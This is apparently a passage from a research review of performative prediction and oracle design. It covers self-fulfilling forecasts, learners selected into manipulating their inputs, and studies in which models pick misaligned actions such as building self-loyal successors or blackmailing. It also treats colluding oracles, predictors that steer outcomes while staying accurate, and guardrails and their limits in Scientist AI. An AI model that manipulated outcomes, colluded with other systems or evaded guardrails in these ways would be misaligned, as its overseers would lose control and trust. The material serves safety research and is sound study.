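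The footbridge campaign's chance of success was f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when the forecaster announced p. Suppose the town runs many similar campaigns and the forecaster starts by announcing 0 for all of them. Of these, 30% succeed, so the developer refits the forecaster to announce 0.3. Now 45% succeed, and the next announcements are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625. Each refit halves the distance to 0.6, the accurate forecast. Starting from 1, the announcements fall toward 0.6 in the same way, even though announcing 1 gave the best expected score.

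### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and colleagues have a name for each of these two forecasts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying it, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produced:

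θ_PS = argmin over θ of the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Here θ varies while the data stay fixed at D(θ_PS), the distribution that the stable model θ_PS produces, so retraining a stable model returns the same model. In the footbridge campaign, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal.

The slope of the expected Brier loss shows why refitting stops where it does:

slope = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p) × (1 − 2p)

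The term 2(p − f(p)) is the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast moves while the success rate stays the same. The other term is the rate of change that comes from the forecast's effect on the success rate. At 0.6 they are 0 and −0.1. Refitting takes the observed campaigns as given, so it responds only to the first term and stops at 0.6, where that term is zero. A developer who tried different announcements and compared their scores afterwards would find that higher ones did better. The forecaster can be the same simple program in both cases, with no preference about footbridges or its own score. The developer's update rule determines whether it stays at the accurate forecast of 0.6 or moves to higher forecasts that raise the success rate.

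### When refitting converges

Refitting doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

The constant ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the distribution of cases can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far. For a yes-or-no event, this is the change in its probability, so ε is the steepest slope of f. β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss.

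Changing the deployed parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. Since the loss curves upward by at least γ, its minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every refit brings the model closer to the stable point. For the Brier loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the footbridge campaign, ε is 0.5. If the first announcement is 0, the theorem guarantees a forecast within 0.01 of the stable point after nine refits, though it actually takes six.

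Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. If the loss is linear in the forecast, γ is 0 and the best forecast is always at one end of the permitted range. Refitting can then jump between the two ends forever, however weak the forecast's influence on the outcome. With the reaction f(p) = 1 − p, convergence fails because ε is exactly 1.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. With f(p) = 1 − p, refitting to only the latest round from 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, but a forecaster fitted to both rounds together announces 0.5, the fixed point. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another method, which adds a penalty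 to prevent large jumps between successive models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates stability in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions.

A stable model can still have a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues show that it lies within 2Lε/γ of the optimal model, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the outcome. For the footbridge campaign, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that when εβ/γ lies between one half and one, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk. For example, suppose donors follow the forecast more closely, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. Refitting then leads to an announcement of 0.5 from any starting point. The expected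 loss there is 0.25, the highest for any announcement, while announcing 0 or 1 would give 0.1.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* therefore recommends minimising performative risk directly. This makes sense for a developer who wants low losses, but it also rewards the model for influencing the outcome. In the last example, the two optimal announcements would push the campaign toward near-certain failure or near-certain success, and both score equally well. The stable forecast of 0.5 has a higher loss, but it is better for anyone who wants a predictor that only predicts.

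### Selecting predictors by their results

The town can arrive at the optimal announcement without anyone calculating it. Suppose it tries three forecasters, which always announce a probability of success of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 respectively, and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Their expected losses are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, so over enough campaigns the town keeps the one that always announces 1. None of the three has a model of the donors. Over fewer campaigns, luck can decide which one is kept, because the gap between the best and the worst is small compared with the variation from one campaign to the next. Each forecaster would need about 420 campaigns before the gap was twice its standard error.

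Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on learning algorithms. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a recommender system scored on predicting clicks can improve by understanding its users better, but also by changing what they like or driving some of them away, until those who remain are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training.

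Researchers built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly exploit any incentive that wasn't hidden. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number will be zero at the next step. The exaggerated prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but makes the other number easier to predict at the next.

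The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the learner's reward by 0.5 at the present step and lowers it by 1 at the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners on present reward only, so a myopic learner should defect. A learner that cooperates has failed, because it is giving up reward now to improve its situation later.

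Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic and was scored the same way, but large populations now often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

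Population-based training judged each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. By then, a habitual defector's earlier defections had lowered its reward to −0.5, while a habitual cooperator got 0. The training therefore copied cooperators more often, even though no individual learner had any reason to cooperate. Failures also occurred when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation correlates with high reward.

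The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move from past experience, and set it to ignore all future reward. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came after it had already cooperated, when the rewards were better. Demski argued in *Partial Agency* that training without credit across time tends to weaken this kind of behaviour, but here it survived. The researchers had to start the learner with a made-up memory and a favourable first state, and without them it always defected.

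Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners around among copies of the environment after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit on the next step goes to whichever learner takes its place, so cooperating gives it no advantage over its rivals when learners are chosen for copying. Context swapping brought the results of both tests back to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run that used context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

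Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. They designed the simulation so that showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users whose interests the site served well visited more often. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. The version with population-based training differed only in that it copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

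Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner and changed the users faster. A single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, those trained with copying changed the users more than those trained without it if their accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. This suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence. Context swapping slowed learning when there was no copying, and with copying it had no significant effect on how much the users changed. The researchers thought the method unsuitable for this simulation because the copies of the site developed different audiences, so a recommender suited to one was wrong for another.

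These are toy environments, and the simulated users changed because Krueger and colleagues programmed them to. But the experiments do show that adding a selection step can make a system exploit its influence even when the score and the individual learners stay the same. A company that tries several versions of a recommender on live users and keeps the one with the best figures is doing by hand what the copying step did. The danger is probably greatest when each version keeps its own group of users for a long time, because if all the versions share the same users, one that makes them more predictable helps its rivals as much as itself.

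Sharing would not help with the footbridge, because a forecast of certain success makes the campaign it describes more likely to succeed. The forecaster benefits immediately, so moving it to another town for the next campaign would make no difference.

### Text about AI as training data for AI

A much slower loop may run through the text that language models learn from. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) raises the possibility that writing about dangerous AI helps to produce it. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, journalism and safety research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and they learn from it what an AI is likely to do. If a developer then tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it may continue the text as the AIs in those texts would. People would write about the resulting incidents,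 and later models would be trained on what they wrote.

This resembles a self-fulfilling forecast such as the footbridge one, which changed an outside event by influencing the donors who read it. In Turner's hypothesis, however, the descriptions change the model's own behaviour through training, so no reader has to believe them. People make the predictions, and the model fulfils them. Training doesn't reward the model for influence, because its loss depends only on how well it predicts existing text. A model could learn to act like a deceptive AI from a novel in the same way that it could learn to send vans like a dispatcher from a dispatcher's log. The loop back to new training data takes months or years and passes through many writers and several generations of models.

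Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the part of the hypothesis that links training text to behaviour. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from data with most text about AI removed, which was 9.3% of the main training data. The data for the other two included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs in one set of documents chose the misaligned action, which served their own ends against their developers' intentions, and those in the other set chose the aligned action.

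The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In a typical scenario, the model must design its own successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the synthetic documents to match them. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents for those. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

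| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, even on questions the documents didn't cover. The evidence for Turner's original worry is weaker. Adding thousands of misaligned examples per question raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% shows little preference. Removing text about AI lowered the rate considerably, but the filter took out neutral and favourable text as well as stories about evil machines, so it is hard to say which removal mattered. Tice and colleagues were also able to do only one training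 run per model.

They then gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on aligned examples. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model trained on misaligned examples chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. Timing seems to matter, because misaligned examples added only near the end of base training left lasting increases in misalignment in some of their other models.

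Researchers at OpenAI repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same kind of documents and a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, but left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

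On the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, the three models scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The effect mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents got similar scores. On the other two, the aligned model did better in a scenario that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, and the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment problems may have mattered more than which choice the fictional AIs in them made. The three models had about the same average score in tests where they acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

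So the finding held in cases similar to the training documents but not in very different ones. OpenAI's researchers used only one dataset and added it late, and they note that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Their result still counts against a strong version of Turner's hypothesis, at least for models that later undergo extensive reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with later training. Turner himself said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

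Early text could also change how later training generalises. Language models sometimes become broadly misaligned after developers train them on bad behaviour in one narrow area. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this effect with artificial data, varying the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. The rate at which misalignment spread to other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Those shares are far higher than is plausible for real web text, so we can infer little about the size of the effect in ordinary models.

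Larger models may also respond differently to synthetic documents. In the discussion of *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, one contributor supported adding aligned examples as a cheap precaution, but pointed to research in which beliefs implanted through synthetic documents were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. A model with enough knowledge of real AI systems might likewise store a million stories about well-behaved AIs separately from its predictions of what an AI will do.

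## Designs that cut or expose the feedback

Most of the trouble with the footbridge forecaster and the newspaper arose because people read the forecast, their reaction changed the outcome, and the outcome then counted toward the forecaster's score. Some designs cut this feedback, usually by scoring only answers that nobody has read. Others keep the feedback but expose it, so that a person or readable code makes the choice that the forecaster would otherwise make unnoticed.

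### Oracles scored when nobody is reading

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two ways to limit this feedback. One is a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only in rare, randomly chosen episodes. In those episodes, a machine hides the answer from everyone and later checks it against events. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. The oracle has no information about which kind of episode it is in when it answers, so the answer with the best expected score is the one that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

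Suppose the courier company's software hides the bridge forecast on one morning in a hundred. On those mornings the bridge is clear 90% of the time, so the best answer is 0.9. The oracle gives the same answer on the other 99 mornings, but then the company posts it, drivers crowd onto the bridge, and the chance that it is clear falls to 0.18. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate the drivers, but its forecast is useless to them. The design would work better for the newspaper if depositors stay calm when no forecast appears, because the best answer is then 0.1, and printing it keeps them calm. A counterfactual oracle suits questions like "How high will the river rise?" but fails where the outcome depends mainly on how readers react.

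The design also wastes data. If one episode in 100 is hidden, an oracle that learns only from hidden episodes needs about 100 times as many episodes as one that learns from all of them, and people get no answer in the hidden ones.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle is scored on answers that people do read, but it has to pick each answer from a short list. A choice among ten options carries about 3.3 bits of information, too little for a persuasive argument or a computer program. The list limits what the oracle can do to its readers, but not what it would gain by influencing them. The newspaper's choice between 0.1 and 0.95 takes only one bit, yet it decides whether there is a run on the bank. Together, 1,000 answers from lists of ten carry as much information as about 400 characters of plain text. The design also can't help with questions whose answer nobody could have put on the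 list, such as Yudkowsky's request for a cure for cancer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, suggests asking the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This idea is related to the counterfactual oracle. A commenter on the paper objected that it fails if AI systems collude.

To see how the objection applies to hidden episodes, suppose the newspaper runs one oracle for a northern bank and another for a southern bank, and a run on either bank spreads to the other. On a day when the machine hides the northern forecast, the paper still prints the southern one. If the southern forecast is alarming, both banks will probably fail. With the earlier figures, a northern forecast of 0.95 then has an expected loss of 0.0475, compared with 0.09 on a calm day. The southern oracle gains nothing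 from raising the alarm that day, but it benefits from the northern oracle's alarm on days when its own forecast is hidden. Two oracles that always forecast failure therefore score better than two that keep depositors calm.

Whether such a pair would arise depends on the training. Gradient descent on the hidden answers doesn't reinforce the printed ones, so by Demski's argument it shouldn't train either oracle to help the other. But a developer who tried several pairs and kept the one with the best scores would select directly for collusion. The commenter was also thinking of superhuman systems, which might work out how to collude without being trained to. Hiding all related forecasts on the same days would remove the benefit, if someone knew which forecasts were related.

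### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

A designer can also ask the forecaster what each possible action would lead to and let someone else choose the action. This exposes the link, but it has the problem with conditional forecasts, because the company can score only the forecast for the action it takes.

Suppose a van would arrive on time 60% of the time if it took the bridge and 10% of the time if it went through the old town. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the company picks the bridge, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the forecaster gives the bridge 0.05 and the old town an honest 0.1, the company picks the old town, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Because the van never takes the bridge, the company doesn't find out that the 0.05 was false. The forecaster's record improves, while the share of parcels that arrive on time falls from 60% to 10%.

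Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that randomising the choice can make honest forecasting the best strategy again. The company has to give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the score by the chance of the action it takes. Suppose it takes the route with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other route 1% of the time. A loss on the less likely route then counts 100 times. The chance of taking a route and the division by that chance cancel out, so the forecaster's expected loss is the sum of its losses on the two routes, whichever route its forecasts favour. Honest forecasts give an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The false forecast for the bridge raises it to 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the company's choice.

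This does the courier company little harm, because sending one van in a hundred through the old town makes only 0.5% more parcels late. A hospital would have to withhold an effective treatment from one patient in a hundred. Nobody would take a catastrophic action at random to keep an adviser honest. The company could lower the chance to one in a million, but then it would have to multiply the adviser's score by a million on the rare occasion when it took the worse route. If the company isn't willing to take that route, the adviser again has an incentive to lie.

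Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids random choices by making two forecasters compete. Both forecast the result of every action, the company picks an action, and each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's. Suppose the rival honestly reports 0.6 for the bridge and 0.1 for the old town. If the other forecaster falsely reports 0.05 for the bridge and the van goes through the old town, where both forecast 0.1, both score zero. If the van takes the bridge anyway, the dishonest forecaster loses. Sending the van down a more predictable road raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so it improves neither one's score.

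*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that forecasters in a zero-sum contest for accuracy have no incentive to influence the choice of action, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes, even where the environment rewarded it. In models that had already learned to do so, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more completely than removing the reward did.

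If the forecasts are not conditional on the action, a forecaster can gain by causing a bank run. Suppose the newspaper printed the average of two forecasts of the bank's failure, and both were 0.1. Either forecaster could switch to 0.95, which would raise the average to 0.525, start a run and leave its rival badly wrong. Demski's economist described the same incentive, in which traders profit by causing surprises. If both forecasters instead give the chance of failure for each possible headline, and an editor picks the headline, neither gains from a run.

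My arithmetic for the van also assumes that the rival forecasters have the same information. If one has better information about the old town, it scores better whenever the van goes there, so it again has an incentive to steer the van there. Collusion is less of a problem than with counterfactual oracles, because whatever one forecaster gains, the other loses.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij suggest scoring a forecast by its estimated distance from the probability it brings about. In the footbridge campaign, exaggerating improved the score because it made the outcome less uncertain. Suppose the town gives two similar campaigns the same forecast p and records their results as y₁ and y₂, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the results are independent, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals, on average, the squared distance between p and the probability of success, without the added uncertainty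 of the outcome. Its average is 0 for the accurate forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1. But this method needs two independent outcomes for every forecast. It also gives the newspaper's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.95 the same average score, because both have an error of zero.

### Facts, claims and interventions in Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a single design meant to deal with all these links. The paper sets out requirements for the system and proves what would follow from them, but leaves much of the engineering open. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI.

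The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement and its context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which comes from updating a prior on a fixed set of data. The prior favours short causal explanations of the world.

Scientist AI would get a series of facts about who wrote what in a dispatcher's log, and when, whereas a language model gets the log itself to imitate. Every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations include only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, for example, is a communication act, so it enters the data as the fact that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025.

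Bengio and colleagues also require the system to consider that someone may have made a claim because it is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations for why the person made the claim, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. This trains the predictor to judge whether a claim is true separately from who would make it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that the predictor therefore never learns to imitate the goals and deceptions in human writing.

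This separation is expensive, because a developer has to label all the data and can't start from an ordinary pretrained language model. It could also fail in subjects such as politics, where there are many claims and few measurements. The predictor might then treat "X is true" as meaning little more than "people like to say X". Bengio and colleagues say developers need to test the assumption that the predictor distinguishes the two, for example by checking whether a statement keeps its probability when someone translates or paraphrases it.

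The separation also leaves imitation possible. The same paper argues that a good Scientist AI predictor would retain the information needed to predict the next word of any text. A scaffold could query the predictor for the probability of each possible first word in a saboteur's next log entry, choose one, and repeat for each following word until it had the saboteur's orders.

Scientist AI also treats a published forecast as an intervention. The courier company can ask how likely the bridge is to be clear if someone sets the website to show 0.9, and a good predictor will answer 0.18. The predictor can't infer anything about earlier causes, such as the weather, from a figure that someone has set, as in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which describes a world without its answer, this predictor describes the world that each possible answer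 would produce.

Every such question has a single correct answer under the posterior, so the predictor doesn't need to find a fixed point. Instead, the scaffold searches for fixed points by querying the predictor about different figures, and finds 0.5 for the bridge and both 0.1 and 0.95 for the bank.

Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between such forecasts by explicit, audited criteria. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of a specified harm, which would lead the newspaper to print 0.1. Another is to prefer the forecast with the smallest remaining error, but this can't decide between two exact fixed points, since neither has any error. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish the figure that comes closest. For the drivers who all switch roads at a forecast of 0.5, that figure is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3, so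 it might be better to publish nothing.

The scaffold is goal-directed by the behavioural test, because it would print a different forecast if the effects were different. Its advantage is that an auditor can read and change its criterion. The newspaper's Brier score also favoured one outcome, but nobody had written that down.

### Training that ignores consequences

Leaving the choice to the scaffold would achieve little if training had already taught the predictor to prefer some outcomes. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly so that he is right. He can do this only because he influences the result, and he has a reason to do it only if someone rewards him for being right.

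Consequence-invariant training removes this reward. The loss, the updates and the choice of which version of the predictor to keep must not depend on the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. The town that kept whichever footbridge forecaster had the best results would break this rule. So would Krueger and colleagues' population-based training if it selected a predictor by its results in use. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. Training penalises it for giving a probability that differs from the posterior, but not for causing a bad outcome.

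The rule lets developers add results observed after deployment to the data for a later training run, so a hospital could still refit its model on patients whose treatment the old forecasts changed. The rule could make refitting safer, because the new data would include the forecasts that the doctors saw, and the next model could learn how they affected treatment and survival. But the safety proof covers only one training run on a fixed dataset.

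Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities.

They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct once published, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. To bring it to position 5, the predictor would forecast 3/4 whenever the marker was left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was right of 5. Starting from 0, the marker would reach 5 in ten steps on average.

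A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't favor 5 over −5. It must give a step to the right from any position the same probability as a step to the left from the mirror-image position. If it pulls the marker toward 5 on one side, it must pull equally hard toward −5 on the other. It can still steer the marker toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The real world may have few symmetries that rule out a particular kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They require the training process, rather than the predictor, to be symmetric, since any real predictor will make some lopsided errors. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour.

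### The bound on dangerous predictors

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it has the predictor estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by at least a threshold amount. Printing a forecast of 0.95 would raise the log-odds of the bank's failure by 5.1, while printing 0.1 would leave them unchanged.

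In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. This works only if withholding the answer is safe, which it may not be for a hospital that still has to decide whom to treat without a forecast.

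A guardrail can also fail if the predictor underestimates harm at the crucial moments. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If a vast number of predictors were drawn at random, as at the start of training, and sorted into narrow bands by their loss, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

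The proof shows that in each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. How useful this bound is depends on the values of the two factors. Nobody has estimated either one, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. If C_bad were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

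The argument that R_shell is small starts from the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

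If the mistakes aren't independent, the share could be far larger. A single false belief, such as the belief that flattery can't harm a lonely person, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in 100 had that belief, R_shell would be at least 1/100 in that band. Neural networks apply what they have learned across many similar cases, so their mistakes often come in groups.

An appendix to the paper makes the argument geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. If 10,000 answers out of a billion matter to the harm, then by the appendix's formula, the chance that even 1% of the total squared error falls on those answers is below e to the power of −29 million. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful errors can stop being this rare if they lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. A shared false belief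 could be one such case.

Their case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training. If the training signal contains no information about consequences, training could favour dangerous predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients. They suggest testing whether such features help to identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, and searching for dangerous predictors in each band. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

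A comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* shows how much the first factor requires us to accept. The commenter described drawing a network's weights at random until the network has a low loss, and thought people would not consider this safer than gradient descent. R_shell measures the danger of almost exactly this method. No training has pushed these random networks toward any outcome, which supports Bengio's side. But it would take far too long to find a random network that predicts the world well, so nobody knows what such networks are like.

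Bengio and colleagues have a fallback that needs neither factor. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system is safe if the posterior's guarded answers are safe over the whole deployment. That safety is still an assumption, because answers that each pass the guardrail can together create a large risk. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and these effects added together, a risk of 1 in 100,000 would grow to about 18%.

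The safety proof excludes agentic scaffolds built on the predictor and deployments in which several predictors interact, so it doesn't cover the two banks' colluding oracles or a dispatch program that acts on the predictor's answers. It also excludes misuse, adversarial queries and deliberately manipulated training data. The proof measures danger by the posterior's own estimate, so it can miss a hazard that isn't evident from the data.

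### Objections and replies

The 2026 paper addresses many of the points that critics raised about the 2025 proposal. One commenter argued that a very capable system might choose among several world models that all fit the data but each give a different set of consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues' design avoids this choice in principle, because it weights every model by its posterior probability and combines their answers. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior, and its errors leave some freedom in which answers it gives.

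The same commenter thought that a powerful predictor would form hypotheses about itself, and that something like a persistent goal could arise wherever its model of the world didn't match reality. This would require neither hidden goals nor inaccurate predictions, and the marker on the line shows how a predictor could steer while still predicting accurately. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards steering, that the predictor keeps no memory between queries, and that the scaffold chooses among fixed points. This is a good answer for the marker, where code can search the possible forecasts, but a weaker one for a long series of forecasts whose combined effects nobody has thought to ask about.

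*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the older worry that a tool's answer to how to cure cancer may include building an agent to do it. The 2026 design makes this less direct, because the predictor only gives probabilities for statements and something else has to propose the plan. The guardrail can also estimate the harm from releasing an answer. But a system that proposes plans and uses the predictor to rate them is an agentic scaffold, so the proof doesn't cover the system a cancer researcher would probably want.

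The post also argues that nobody can learn causes from correlations alone, and that a system has to act to discover them. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that an AI relying on this would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. Bengio and colleagues would include medical studies and repeated experiments in the data, along with small deliberate tests of how published predictions change events. The results of a randomised trial are evidence about causes no matter who ran it. The post's other point, that choosing its own experiments helps a system learn, is stronger, and Gwern had made it too.

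The 2026 paper would let a scaffold search databases or run simulations, as long as success means making better predictions. A commenter on the 2025 proposal suggested that if a non-agentic system needs more computing power than an agentic one to reach the same ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency that the design removed. The commenter thought settling this might take experiments, and the paper offers no estimate.

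Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words, including beliefs that serve an optimiser inside the network. Their design has the Explainer output the reasons behind a prediction so that people can inspect them, but they say this only partly solves the problem.

### Predictors as safety checks

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a predictor helps when it checks an agent's actions. The predictors were language models, so the results don't test Scientist AI itself, but they are relevant to one of the jobs its designers intend for it.

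Four models carried out simulated household tasks and digital office tasks. The office tasks had rules about which tools and information the models could use. Each model worked under three conditions: without predictions, with a predictor it could consult but didn't have to follow, and with a gate that checked eligible actions before the agent could take them and sent blocked ones back for revision. The same model normally served as both agent and predictor. The table compares the results without predictions and with the gate.

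| Acting model | Office: safety score (0–100) | Office: task completion score (0–100) | Household: tasks confirmed successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

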